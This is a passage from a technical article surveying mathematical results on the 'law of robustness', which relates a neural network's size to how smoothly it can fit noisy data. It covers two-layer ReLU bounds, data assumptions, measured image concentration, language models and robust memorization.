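Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, obtained

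L ≥ (c/(AB)) × √(n/k),

where A limits the combined length of the output weights, B limits the length of each unit's input weights, and c is about 0.007. This has the conjectured form if A and B stay fixed as the network grows. But a smooth fit may need larger weights than that. In the network with one unit per training point described earlier, whose L is at most 10, A is 10√n. With A that large, the bound is close to zero. The theorem of Bubeck and Sellke, published a few months later, is much less sensitive, since the size of the weights enters only through a logarithm.

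### Why kinks cannot cancel

Yitzchak Shmalo, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, removed the limit on weights in July 2026 for every continuous activation function made of straight pieces, including ReLU. The main theorem of *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* implies that, with high probability, any such network that fits random labels satisfies

L ≥ c × √(n / (k × log(Cknd))),

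where c and C depend only on the number of straight pieces. This is the conjecture apart from the logarithm.

No finite grid can cover weights of unlimited size, so Shmalo puts the grid on the functions that the networks compute. Very different weights can give the same function. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and offset by 1,000 and dividing its output weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged. Shmalo therefore rewrites every network in a standard form before counting.

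A ReLU unit is zero on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and rises at a constant slope on the other, so its graph has a kink along the hyperplane. In the standard form, each unit's input weights have length 1, and a single coefficient, α, gives the change in slope at the kink. Units with kinks on the same hyperplane merge into one. For example, two units with coefficients of 1,000,000 and −999,999 become one unit with a coefficient of 1.

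The key step is to show that |α| ≤ 2L for every remaining unit. Each unit's hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others, because two different hyperplanes meet in a much thinner set, just as two different lines in a plane meet in at most one point. Near that point, every other unit has a constant slope, so crossing the hyperplane at a right angle changes the slope of the whole function by exactly α. That slope must stay between −L and L, so |α| can be at most 2L. If L is 5, no coefficient in the standard form exceeds 10, however large the original weights were.

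This holds even when two units have kinks on nearly identical hyperplanes. With coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000, the units almost cancel once the input is past both hyperplanes, but the slope in the thin strip between them is about 10,000, so L is still large. Shmalo planted pairs like this in random networks as a numerical check, and the largest coefficient stayed within 2L in all 27 trials.

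On the sphere, the limit on α is looser for hyperplanes far from the centre, which cut off only a small cap, but this does not change the final bound. The argument holds only in three or more dimensions. On a circle, each kink consists of two points, and Shmalo constructs four units with large coefficients whose kinks cancel exactly.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for bounded weights. Each of the k units has a direction with d coordinates, an offset and a limited coefficient, so if N is the number of grid points, log N is about kd times a logarithmic factor. Substituting this into L ≥ √(nd/log N) cancels d and gives L ≥ √(n/k), up to a logarithmic factor.

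Shmalo calls depth two the critical depth because the law holds there without a limit on weights and fails at depth three. But the two-layer theorem covers only piecewise-linear activation functions, and the three-layer counterexample uses an activation function that nobody can write down. Three-layer ReLU networks with unlimited weights could therefore still obey the law.

### A matching network, and the gaps that remain

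For the widest networks, the two-layer law is exact up to the logarithm. Shmalo gives a ReLU network with 2n units that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with L below 5. Each training point has two units. The first starts to rise when the inner product of the input with the training point passes ¾, and the second stops the rise at 1. Inner products on the sphere never exceed 1, so the second unit is never active there, and n units would be enough.

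This improves on the limit of 10 for the earlier network of Bubeck and colleagues, but the training points must be closer to perpendicular, with inner products of at most ⅛. For 100,000 random points, that requires about 3,000 dimensions, whereas the earlier network works in 1,000.

For narrower networks, nobody has shown that two layers can reach √(n/k). The bump functions with fewer coordinates reach the corresponding rate for their number of parameters, but they are not two-layer networks. Bubeck and colleagues have a ReLU construction for intermediate widths, but its L grows like (n/k) log d. With 100,000 points and 10,000 units, n/k is 10 and √(n/k) is 3.2. Bubeck and colleagues do reach √(n/k) for some of the smallest possible networks, but only when the fit is approximate, the activation is a power function such as t² or t⁴, and n is close to the matching power of d.

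Experiments have not settled the question. Bubeck and colleagues trained networks on 100 to 2,000 random points and found that the largest gradient grew roughly linearly with √(n/k). Shmalo trained three networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth fits, and found almost no change with width.

| Units k | √(n/k) | Largest gradient found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.83 | 5.52 |
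| 96 | 1.41 | 4.88 |
| 384 | 0.71 | 4.75 |

The difference may come partly from where they measured gradients. Bubeck and colleagues measured them only at new random inputs, whereas Shmalo also measured them at the training points, near which a network that memorizes labels can be much steeper. The penalty was only a stand-in for L, and Shmalo did not train to its true minimum, so smoother narrow or wide networks may exist.

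The logarithm in the lower bound is another gap. For n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and k = 10,000, log(knd) is about 28, which lowers the bound from 3.2 to 0.6 before constants are included. Shmalo removes n from the logarithm when n is much larger than kd². For widths somewhat below n, he reduces the remaining problem to a single unproved estimate.

Smooth activation functions, such as the S-shaped curves of older networks, need a different argument because they have no kinks. Two smooth units with almost the same offset and coefficients of 1,000 and −1,000 can add up to a gentle curve, so a small L no longer limits the coefficients. Shmalo proves the conjectured rate for every Lipschitz activation function, but only for very narrow networks, of at most about log n/log log n units, and only when n is large enough compared with d. With more than three units, d must also be large enough compared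 with n, which means at least n^(1/3) for four units and √n for five, up to logarithmic factors. For other networks with smooth activations, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem already covers weights up to any fixed power of n and d, so only the cases with larger weights are still open.

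## What the theorem requires of the data

The calculations so far have used random points on a sphere and, in most cases, labels chosen by coin flip. Photographs are not distributed this way, and most of their labels are correct. How far the law applies to photographs depends on the theorem's two assumptions about data, isoperimetry and noise.

### Which inputs qualify

Isoperimetry means that any smooth function has nearly the same output for most inputs. The standard examples Bubeck and Sellke list are normal distributions with equal spread in every direction and points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. The property remains when a small independent disturbance is added to normally distributed inputs. Peter notes that it also remains after a smooth transformation. Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant G turns k normally distributed numbers into a picture. A smooth function of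 the picture is then also a function of those k numbers, at most G times as steep. The law holds with k in place of the number of pixels, and the bound on L is divided by G.

Inputs can also lie on a curved surface inside the space of all possible images. If the surface curves roughly as a sphere does (its Ricci curvature must be positive and proportional to its dimension), the law holds with the surface's dimension in place of d. Bubeck and Sellke hope something similar is true of real images, but they call this view optimistic.

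A single high-variance direction is enough to violate isoperimetry. Suppose images have a typical length of 1 and overall brightness accounts for a fifth of their variance. Position along the brightness direction is a function with L = 1, and its standard deviation is √0.2, or about 0.45, regardless of the number of pixels. If the images are normally distributed, the d in the isoperimetric inequality has to be replaced by 1 divided by the highest-variance direction's share of the total variance, which gives 1/0.2 = 5 here.

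Heavy-tailed data can also fail the theorem's requirement. In Peter's example, each coordinate independently follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially. In 1,000 dimensions, a given coordinate has about a 1 in 7 million chance of exceeding 0.5 in absolute value. For a normal distribution, the chance is less than 1 in 10^55. The difference matters because the proof multiplies such chances over all the training points.

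### Clusters

Photographs of cats and lorries presumably form separate clusters, which also violates isoperimetry. If half the inputs lie close to one point and half close to another point 1 away, a function with L only slightly above 2 can output −1 on one cluster and +1 on the other, and a good classifier has to do something like this. But on a single isoperimetric distribution, an even split between −1 and +1 needs an L of around √d, so no accurate classifier of two equally common classes could be smooth, whatever its size.

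The theorem allows the data to be a mixture of clusters, provided each cluster satisfies isoperimetry. A model may have a different average output on each cluster. The number of clusters, k, must be limited because a model can use those averages to fit noise. With n/k training points in a cluster, the noise there averages to about σ × √(k/n), and a function that is constant on each cluster can match that average. For ten clusters and 100,000 points, this is only 0.01σ. With one point per cluster, the noise does not average out, and the function can match all of it.

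Suppose every input comes from a fixed catalogue of a million pictures, all at least 1 apart. A designer who knows the catalogue can build a model with a bump of radius ½ at each picture and one parameter for the height of each bump. Trained on 100,000 noisy examples, this model fits every label with L = 2, except for the few pictures that appear more than once. It has ten parameters per training point, whereas a fit this smooth in 1,000 dimensions would need 250 according to the formula √(nd/p). The model needs fewer because it does not have to learn where the pictures are, which took up nearly all the parameters in the previous section's bump construction.

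Bubeck and Sellke's formal statement requires nε² to be at least 10,000 × k × log(8k/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For ten clusters, δ = 0.1 and an exact fit to coin-flip labels, n must be at least 670,000, about eleven times the size of MNIST. The true limit is probably much milder, since the constants are as loose here as elsewhere in the proof. Peter also reports, from a companion paper, that a weighted average over clusters can replace the concentration constant of the worst cluster, so a rare cluster that is badly spread out does little harm.

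### Weaker assumptions and weaker bounds

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. On this ball, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L. This bound gives an inequality like the isoperimetric one but without the factor d, and the rest of the proof then yields L ≥ ε × √(n/p), up to constants and logarithms.

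Wu and colleagues conclude that a parameter count p of about n may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. They point out that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR10. But a weaker lower bound does not show that smaller models can fit the data smoothly, and this bound is nearly vacuous. Wu and colleagues also proved that any fit below the noise level, smooth or not, takes about nε² parameters. With at least that many, ε × √(n/p) is at most 1, so apart from logarithms the bound never requires a model to be steep.

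*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) explains why some assumption about concentration is unavoidable. A model's outputs lie between −1 and 1, which already limits how far they can stray from their average. A concentration inequality is useful only if it improves on that limit for functions with L above 1. Isoperimetry improves on it for L up to about √d, whereas the inequality for general bounded inputs does so only for L below 1.

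Wu and colleagues describe their bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj for weights of limited size. However, their bound of √(n/p) is smaller than the conjectured √(n/k) for a network with k units by a factor of about √d.

The other bound does not depend on p. L must be at least of order ε × n^(1/d), because n points in a d-dimensional ball cannot all be much further apart than n^(−1/d). With 100,000 points, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 in 1,000 dimensions, so crowding is not a problem, but it rises to 3.2 in 10 dimensions. Even in 10 dimensions, the proved constants are so small that the bound exceeds 1 only beyond about 10^29 points.

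Wu and colleagues suggest that when a dataset is very large relative to its dimension, it may help to train on less of it or to pad the inputs with extra coordinates. That makes sense only for a model that has to fit the noise. A model that averages out the noise benefits from more data. The same paper shows that for some data sources, a learner restricted to functions with L near 1 cannot predict well until the number of examples is exponential in d.

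The Poincaré inequality is an assumption of intermediate strength. It says that the variance of a function's output is at most a constant times 1/d times its average squared gradient. A smooth function's outputs then typically stay within about L/√d of their average, as under isoperimetry, but large deviations are less rare. The chance of a deviation of 1 is about exp(−√d/L) instead of exp(−d/L²). For coin-flip labels, the chance that one fixed function fits all n points is therefore about exp(−n√d/L). A family with p parameters can make up for this only if p is at least about n√d/L, which gives

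L ≥ n√d/p.

Bubeck and Sellke mention this version in passing. Under it, a smooth fit needs at least n√d parameters instead of nd.

In November 2026, Peter showed that the original rate still holds under the weaker assumption if the family of models is not too large. The condition is Q ≤ 61n, where Q is p times the logarithm from the grid, plus a small term for the confidence level. With that logarithm at 31, as in the earlier illustration, the condition allows only about two parameters per training point, so it excludes the heavily overparameterized models for which the law is most interesting. Even when the condition holds, √(nd/Q) and n√d/Q differ by less than a factor of 8 for Q between n and 61n.

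For larger families, Peter proves the rate n√d/Q and constructs an example that attains it, so the loss does sometimes occur. But the example requires Q to be more than 268 million times n and the inputs to have a separate dimension for every function in the family. A network with 100 parameters per training point has a Q of about 3,100n, and nobody knows whether the original rate holds in that range.

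Peter's result covers log-concave distributions of a suitable scale, which have a single hump and tails that fall at least exponentially, as in the Laplace example. The published estimate weakens the bound on L by a factor of √(log d), about 2.6 in 1,000 dimensions. A proof of the KLS conjecture, a well-known problem in convex geometry, appeared in October 2026 and removes that factor. If images fall in separate clusters, their distribution has many humps, so the result could apply at most within a cluster. Peter leaves such mixtures as an open problem.

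For n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and an exact fit to coin-flip labels, the four bounds compare as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| Assumption about the inputs | L at least about | With 100,000 parameters | With 10,000,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 32 | 3.2 |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 32 | 0.32 |
| Bounded | √(n/p) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Bounded, model of any size | n^(1/d) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

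### How concentrated real images are

Researchers have measured concentration in image datasets to study a different question. If images were strongly concentrated, anyone could fool any classifier that gets a few percent of them wrong, because nearly every image would be close to one it misclassifies. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for regions that contain a given share of the images and grow as little as possible when expanded by a set distance. They built the regions from boxes or balls using one part of the dataset and measured the growth on another part.

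On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, an earlier method found a region that grew from 5.9% of the images to 18.1%. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found a region that grew much less, from 5.2% to 6.3%, by using half-spaces, which consist of everything on one side of a flat cut. They also tested both methods on synthetic normal data in 784 dimensions, where theory shows that a region holding 5% of the points must grow to at least 26.0%. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4%, while the earlier method's region grew to 89.8%.

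A classifier with 5% errors could, in principle, be wrong on only about 6% of CIFAR10 images under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong on more than half. On MNIST, their network appeared close to the best possible by the 2019 estimate, with 10.7% errors under attack against a limit of 8.3%. The half-space estimate of that limit is under 2%. Both groups concluded that concentration is not the main reason image classifiers are fragile.

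Slow growth makes it easier to build a robust classifier, but it conflicts with the law of robustness's assumption that regions grow fast. Using straight-line distance, as the theorem does, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a CIFAR10 region that grew from 5.1% to 6.6% when they added everything within 0.98. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of the brightness range, so 0.98 is about 7% of the typical distance from the average image. If the pixel values were independent and normally distributed, the same region would have grown to about 99%.

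Regions of a normal distribution with unequal spreads can grow as slowly as those measured in the real images. Prescott and colleagues proved that the slowest-growing region of such a distribution is a half-space cut across the widest direction. That direction would have to hold about a third of the total variance to match the measured growth, which corresponds to a d of about 3 in the isoperimetric inequality. On this rough calculation, the theorem applied to CIFAR10 as a single distribution gives little more than the bound for arbitrary bounded data.

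The law's conclusion may still hold for such images. A wide direction like brightness lets a smooth function vary a lot, but that variation does not help it fit random labels to thousands of equally bright images. The proof bounds every function's variation by what the widest direction allows, which is looser than necessary here. Dividing the images into clusters might give a larger d, but these measurements treat each dataset as a whole, so they cannot show whether it would.

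*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that concentration estimated from samples may not match the underlying distribution's. This matters less here, because one slow-growing region, confirmed on held-out images, is enough to show that concentration is weak. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that limits on robustness also depend on the labels, which a search over all possible regions ignores. That is a reason to doubt that a real classifier could reach 6%, but it does not make the images more concentrated.

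Von Berg and colleagues tried to vary concentration by changing the variance of the inputs. They trained four-layer networks, with 128 to 2,048 units per layer, on normally distributed inputs in 784 dimensions, and measured the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. When the variance was low, this distance grew with width and then levelled off. When the variance was high, it fluctuated and fell for the widest networks. The researchers suggest that weak concentration can undo the benefit of width, but they say that confirming this would require more widths and more complex datasets.

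The experiment is less informative than it looks. Raising the variance only scales up the inputs, and dividing a network's first-layer weights by the same factor lets it fit the scaled inputs as well as it fit the originals. The different trend probably comes from the effect of large inputs on training. The labels also followed a linear rule, which a single unit can represent, so the law does not imply that wider networks should do better on this task.

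### Why the labels must be noisy

Suppose the label of a point on the sphere is half its height. A linear function with L = ½ computes this label with at most d parameters, so it fits any number of examples exactly. For data like these, no lower bound on the number of parameters that grows with n can hold. The noise term z in the proof is zero at every point for these data, so an exact fit does not require the model to match any noise.

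Some of the noise in real datasets is simple error. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If labels of +1 and −1 were wrong that often, at random, σ² would be 0.13 and σ would be 0.36. An exact fit would then need an L of at least about 0.36 × √(nd/p), and the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit would fall from nd to about 0.13nd. Mistakes count as noise only when the picture does not determine them. If annotators always mistake one breed of dog for another, the wrong labels follow a rule that a model can learn.

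With so little noise, the theorem as proved also needs a lot of data. Peter's version requires nε² to be at least 4,096 × log(16/δ). For an exact fit with σ² = 0.13 and a 1% chance of failure, n has to be about 1.8 million or more.

Handwritten digits have even cleaner labels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest a looser reading, in which σ² stands for the difficult part of the learning problem. They estimate it by the error rate of reasonably good models on new, unaltered images, a couple of percent for MNIST. A network whose training error is lower than that would count as fitting below the noise level. This is plausible because a digit that good models get wrong is much like a digit with a random label, and a network may have to memorize it. But the theorem does not cover labels that the images fully determine.

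Von Berg and colleagues prove something close to this reading for classifiers and a different measure of robustness. Their theorem replaces σ² with the lowest error rate that any model in the family can reach on new data. This rate can be above zero because the labels are noisy or because the family is too limited to represent the true rule. If a model's training error is clearly below this rate, its inputs can be far from its decision boundary on average only if p is of order nd.

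The lowest possible error falls as networks get larger. If some setting of the weights classifies every digit correctly, the bound disappears, even if training never finds that setting. Bubeck and Sellke use the error rates of trained models, which may be well above the lowest possible. They believe that a law for clean labels might exist, but that its proof would have to account for how learning algorithms behave as well as what networks can represent.

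### Stopping at the noise level

The lower bound on L is proportional to the margin ε, so it is weak for a model that overfits only a little. If the training error falls a tenth of the way from the noise level to zero, the minimum L is a tenth of that for an exact fit, and a smooth fit needs a hundredth as many parameters. If the error stays at the noise level, ε is zero and the theorem does not constrain L.

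For this reason, Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping, or ending training before the model fits its data completely, as a way around the law. They write that experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter in 2020 confirmed the idea. In those experiments, adversarially trained image classifiers reached their best robust accuracy on new images partway through training. Their robust accuracy then fell on new images while still rising on the training images, a pattern now called robust overfitting. Stopping at the best point was enough to match the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time.

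Robust overfitting would be expected if fitting the last noisy labels makes a network steep near real images, but it does not test the law closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter measured accuracy under attack rather than L. They also judged when to stop by performance on held-out images, whereas the law concerns the point at which training error reaches σ², which is not known precisely for photographs. Robust overfitting could also have causes largely unrelated to noisy labels.

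Stopping training at the noise level, σ², does not guarantee a smooth model either. A model can have a training error of exactly σ² because it misses part of the true rule and fits part of the noise, with the two effects on the error cancelling, and it may still be steep.

### Whether language models fit below the noise level

For a language model, the label is the next token, which the preceding text often doesn't determine. Many words could reasonably follow "she opened the", for example. The labels are therefore noisy, but it is unclear whether language models predict their training text better than the best possible predictor would.

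Von Berg and colleagues write that current language models operate "deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime", with enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero. They give no measurement to support this, and simple counting contradicts it for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model hold about 6.5 trillion bits, or 0.42 bits for each training token. If text has an average of 2 bits of randomness per token, as much as a choice among four equally likely tokens, the best possible predictor has a loss of 2 bits per token. No setting of the weights could then bring the average loss on the training text much below 1.6 bits. Otherwise, the weights and a record of the model's errors would together compress the text further than its randomness allows. The real limit is probably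 higher, because training is unlikely to use every bit of every weight for memorizing.

Newer models are further from interpolation because the amount of training data per active parameter has grown rapidly. This ratio somewhat overstates the change, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the inactive ones can also store information.

Counting rules out a loss near zero, but not a loss slightly below the noise level. When the model sees most passages about once, the loss recorded during training cannot show whether it has fallen that low. A passage seen once is still new to the model when its loss is recorded, and the loss on new text cannot, on average, be below the noise level. A better test would compare the model's loss on passages from earlier in training with its loss on fresh text from the same source. Even a clear gap could be inconclusive.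 If the noise level is 2 bits, a model with a loss of 2.3 bits on new text and 2.1 on old text has memorized something but is still above the noise level.

The law could apply to just the text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licences and famous speeches, because a model that can recite a passage word for word has fit it far below the noise level. If such text made up a thousandth of Llama's training tokens, n would be 15.6 billion, and the model would have about 26 parameters for each of those tokens. Whether that is enough for a smooth fit depends on d, which is hard to define for text. A language model turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, but text presumably varies in far fewer directions.

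Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, also comes closer to what von Berg and colleagues describe. A model with 8 billion parameters that makes several passes over 10 million tokens has 800 parameters per token and may well be able to fit those tokens almost exactly.

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L may be of little use for language models. Von Berg and colleagues point out that self-attention, the operation a language model uses to relate tokens to one another, does not in general have a finite Lipschitz constant. When L is infinite, every lower bound on it is true but uninformative, so a law for such models needs another measure of robustness.

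## How the cost changes with the definition of robustness

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for ordinary classifiers too, because the size of their scores does not affect their answers. A classifier for two classes might compute one score and answer +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. Dividing the score by 100 makes L a hundred times smaller but doesn't change how many answers are wrong, which is how people usually judge a classifier. Rescaling doesn't get around the law of robustness, because the law measures fit by squared error. A model that outputs 0.01 where the label is 1 has a squared error of 0.98 there, so it doesn't fit.

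### Distance to the decision boundary

For this reason, von Berg and colleagues measure robustness in the space of inputs. For each input, they take the distance to the nearest point that gets a different answer, then average it over the data distribution. The average, S, depends only on the classifier's answers, so rescaling the score cannot change it.

Their main theorem covers a finite family of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and is at least n. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry. Suppose that a classifier's error rate on the training data is lower, by a margin ε, than any classifier in the family can achieve on new data. Then, with high probability,

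S ≤ (1/ε) × √(p/(nd)),

up to a constant. For n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, leaving out the constant and the factor 1/ε, S is at most about 0.03 with 100,000 parameters and 0.3 with ten million. It can reach 1 only with about 100 million, which is nd. These limits are the reciprocals of the minimum values of L in the earlier table, so the d-fold cost survives the change of definition.

The proof turns the classifier into a smooth function whose value at each input is the distance to the boundary, positive where the answer is +1 and negative where it is −1. Moving an input by t changes this value by at most t, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. By isoperimetry, it stays within about 1/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. If S is much larger than 1/√d, the classifier therefore gives the same answer almost everywhere. In 1,000 dimensions, a classifier with S = 0.3 gives the rarer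 answer on fewer than one input in a billion. It can fit coin-flip labels only if those rare inputs include about half the training points, and the union bound limits how often that can happen.

As with the original law, a classifier can be both robust and useful only if the classes form separate clusters. Von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of such clusters.

The average distance to the decision boundary obeys the law, although the average squared gradient does not. The networks described earlier, in which one unit handles a group of m training points, show why. Suppose that such a network answers +1 wherever its output is zero. A unit for m points labelled −1 must use one direction for all of them, which is only partly aligned with each point. The unit therefore has to switch on at a distance of order 1/√m from a typical input. Larger groups save parameters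 but bring the boundary closer to typical inputs. Since p is about nd/m, the average distance shrinks like √(p/(nd)), as the theorem allows, while the average gradient stays tiny.

Real networks have continuous parameters, and the usual grid argument fails here. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w × tanh(x), whose only parameter is w. The values w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 are very close, yet they give opposite answers at almost every input. We therefore cannot infer how a classifier behaves from the behaviour of a neighbour at a grid point. One solution is to count only the parameter values that a computer can store, which makes the family of classifiers finite.

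Von Berg and colleagues instead replace S with the average of |score|/L. This is the guaranteed safe radius s/L from the first section, averaged over inputs, and it also stays the same when the score is rescaled. They prove the same rate for it, up to a logarithm. But the guaranteed radius is never more than the true distance to the boundary and may be much less. A network with one very steep spot far from any boundary has a large L and a tiny guaranteed radius, even if its boundary is far from typical inputs. So for continuous parameters, the theorem limits the robustness that L can certify, which is weaker than limiting the network's actual robustness.

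### Other losses and another kind of smoothness

Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, keep the Lipschitz constant but change the measure of training error. Designers of image classifiers usually train them with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy and squared error both belong to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function φ. For a single output z and a label y, the loss is

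φ(y) − φ(z) − φ′(z) × (y − z),

which is the gap at y between the curve φ and its tangent at z. With φ(z) = z², this works out to (y − z)². Cross-entropy comes from adding up terms of the form z log z, one for each class.

For all these losses, and essentially no others, the best possible prediction is the average label for the given input. Each loss therefore has a natural noise level, the expected loss of that best prediction. Das and colleagues subtract the noise level from a model's loss and split the difference into several terms. One of them is never negative, and the rest average to zero. Of those, only one depends on the model's outputs at the training points, and it is essentially the product of the label noise and φ′(f(x)). A model that fits below the noise level must again match the noise, and the rest of the proof goes through much as before. For a model with K outputs, the result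 is

L ≥ (ε/K) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke had already sketched an extension to other losses for models with a single output.

For a classifier, L here measures how steeply the predicted probabilities change. Shrinking the scores no longer reduces L without worsening the fit, because smaller scores push the probabilities towards equality, which raises the loss on examples the model had fitted.

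For cross-entropy, the theorem also requires every label to have at least some fixed probability at every input, and the model's own probabilities to stay away from zero, where the logarithm becomes infinitely steep. If the model's probabilities can fall to 0.001, the general theorem gives a bound 1,000 times weaker, although Das and colleagues also prove a stronger version for cross-entropy. Most photographs do not meet the condition on labels, because few annotators would label a clear picture of a lorry as a cat.

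Bubeck and Sellke asked which notions of smoothness have a trade-off with size, and pointed to the Barron norm, a measure for two-layer networks, as one that does not. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, call it the total weight. They multiply the size of each unit's output weight by the length of its input weight vector, offset included, and sum over the units. They show that fitting random labels, even roughly, can require a total weight of about √n, whatever the size of the network. They also construct networks that approximately fit such data with close to this minimum weight and only about n/d units, roughly the fewest that can fit the data at all.

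For n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, this means about 100 units and a total weight of about 300, ignoring constants and logarithms. The construction adds a few units at a time, each chosen to correlate with the remaining errors. Eric Baum's older method uses about as many units, but its total weight is at least of order n²/√d, or about 300 million here.

However, a small total weight does not make a network hard to attack. The network with 100 units has about 100,000 parameters, so if it fits below the noise level, the usual formula gives an L of at least about 32. The smooth network with one unit per training point has an L of at most 10 but a total weight of about 1.3 million. Measured by the Barron norm, the steeper 100-unit network is better by a factor of thousands.

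### Correct answers around each training point

Another definition of robustness, called robust memorization, requires a network to give the right label everywhere within a fixed radius of each training point. The radius must be less than half the distance between the closest two points with different labels, or the regions around them would touch. Let ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, be the radius as a fraction of this limit. *The Cost of Robustness*, by Yujun Kim, Chaewon Moon and Chulhee Yun, gives upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters a ReLU network needs to robustly memorize any dataset of n points.

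Without robustness, about √n parameters are enough, thanks to the method of reading labels from the digits of a large weight. Kim, Moon and Yun show how many are enough with it, up to constants, logarithms and an extra d parameters for reading the input:

- √n, if ρ is at most 1/(5n√d)
- n × d^(1/4) × √ρ, if ρ is between 1/(5n√d) and 1/(5√d), provided the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small part of each safe zone
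- n × d² × ρ⁴, if ρ is larger

Their lower bound, again up to a constant, is

ρ² × d × min(n, d) + d + √n × min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d).

For a million training points in 1,000 dimensions, the bounds compare as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| ρ | Parameters needed, at least | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000006 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.1 | 12,000 | 100 million |
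| 0.5 | 250,000 | 60 billion |

In the top row, robustness requires no extra parameters, but it gives almost no protection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the closest images with different labels are 1 apart, the safe radius is about 3 billionths. Changing one pixel by one brightness level out of 256 moves an image more than a million times that distance.

At ρ = 0.5, the two bounds differ by a factor of 250,000. Part of the gap arises because Kim, Moon and Yun count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, count only the nonzero weights and show that about nd of them are enough for any ρ below 0.5. In this example, nd is a billion, the same figure as in the law of robustness.

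The first term of the lower bound comes from a dataset in which the origin has one label and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes have the other. The largest possible radius is ½, so the safe zones have a radius of ρ/2. A first layer with m units responds to the input along only m directions, so two inputs that differ only in the remaining directions produce the same output. For any choice of m directions, at least one of the axis points is no more than √(m/d) from the origin when measured along them. If that distance is less than ρ, some input in that point's safe zone produces the same output as some input in the origin's safe zone. The network then can't label both correctly, so m must be at least ρ²d. For ρ = 0.5 and d = 1,000, the first layer needs at least 250 units with 1,000 weights each.

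The networks that achieve the upper bounds first project the inputs onto m random directions. Like storing fewer coordinates, this shrinks the distances between points to about √(m/d) of their original size. The safe zones do not shrink, so they stay apart only if ρ is at most about 0.4 × √(m/d). For small ρ, m can be as low as about log n. The construction then divides the m-dimensional space into a grid of numbered cells and looks up each cell's label by the digit-reading method. For larger ρ, m must grow like ρ²d. Each layer then has about m² weights, which explains the factor ρ⁴d².

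Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study how wide the layers must be instead of how many parameters the network needs. They measure the safe radius as a share of the distance between the closest differently labelled points. For networks with k units per layer, where k is less than d, they prove that some datasets cannot be robustly memorized if this share is above about n^(−2/k), and that every dataset can be if it is below about n^(−2/(k−6))/√d. To keep the safe radius from shrinking as the dataset grows, k must therefore grow in proportion to log n, and that rate is also enough. With d + 6 units per layer and enough layers, every ρ below 1 is achievable.

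The memorizing network with about √n parameters is 12 units wide. In the worst case, its safe radius must eventually shrink as data are added, by a factor of ten for every millionfold increase in n. But the bound that shows this has a constant of 2,416, so at width 12 it doesn't limit the radius until n exceeds 10^22. A width of log n doesn't contradict the 250 units needed at ρ = 0.5, because the known construction of that width works only for ρ below about 1/√d.

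A network can robustly memorize a million points with 2,000 parameters without breaking the law of robustness, because robust memorization doesn't limit steepness outside the safe zones. The grid network is flat inside each zone and can jump from one label to another in an extremely thin strip between cells. Its L can therefore be enormous, and the law requires only that L be large. The network also uses the loophole of huge weights. A million coin-flip labels contain a million bits, so each of the 2,000 parameters would have to hold about 500 bits.

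The proof of the law also gives a lower bound on the number of parameters needed for robust memorization, provided the parameters are of ordinary size. Suppose the inputs are random points on the sphere, the labels are coin flips, and a classifier is fixed before the data are drawn. One of its two answers covers at most half the sphere. By isoperimetry, a random input lies in that region and at least r from its edge with probability at most about exp(−dr²), ignoring constants. To memorize the labels robustly at radius r, the classifier needs about n/2 training points to lie there, which has probability at most about exp(−ndr²). With 16-bit parameters, a union bound over all classifiers then requires the number of parameters p to be at least of order ndr². For n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and a radius of 0.25, this is about 60 million parameters. For a radius of 3 billionths, the formula gives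 far less than one parameter, so the bound adds nothing to the number needed to store the labels.

### Robustness on new data

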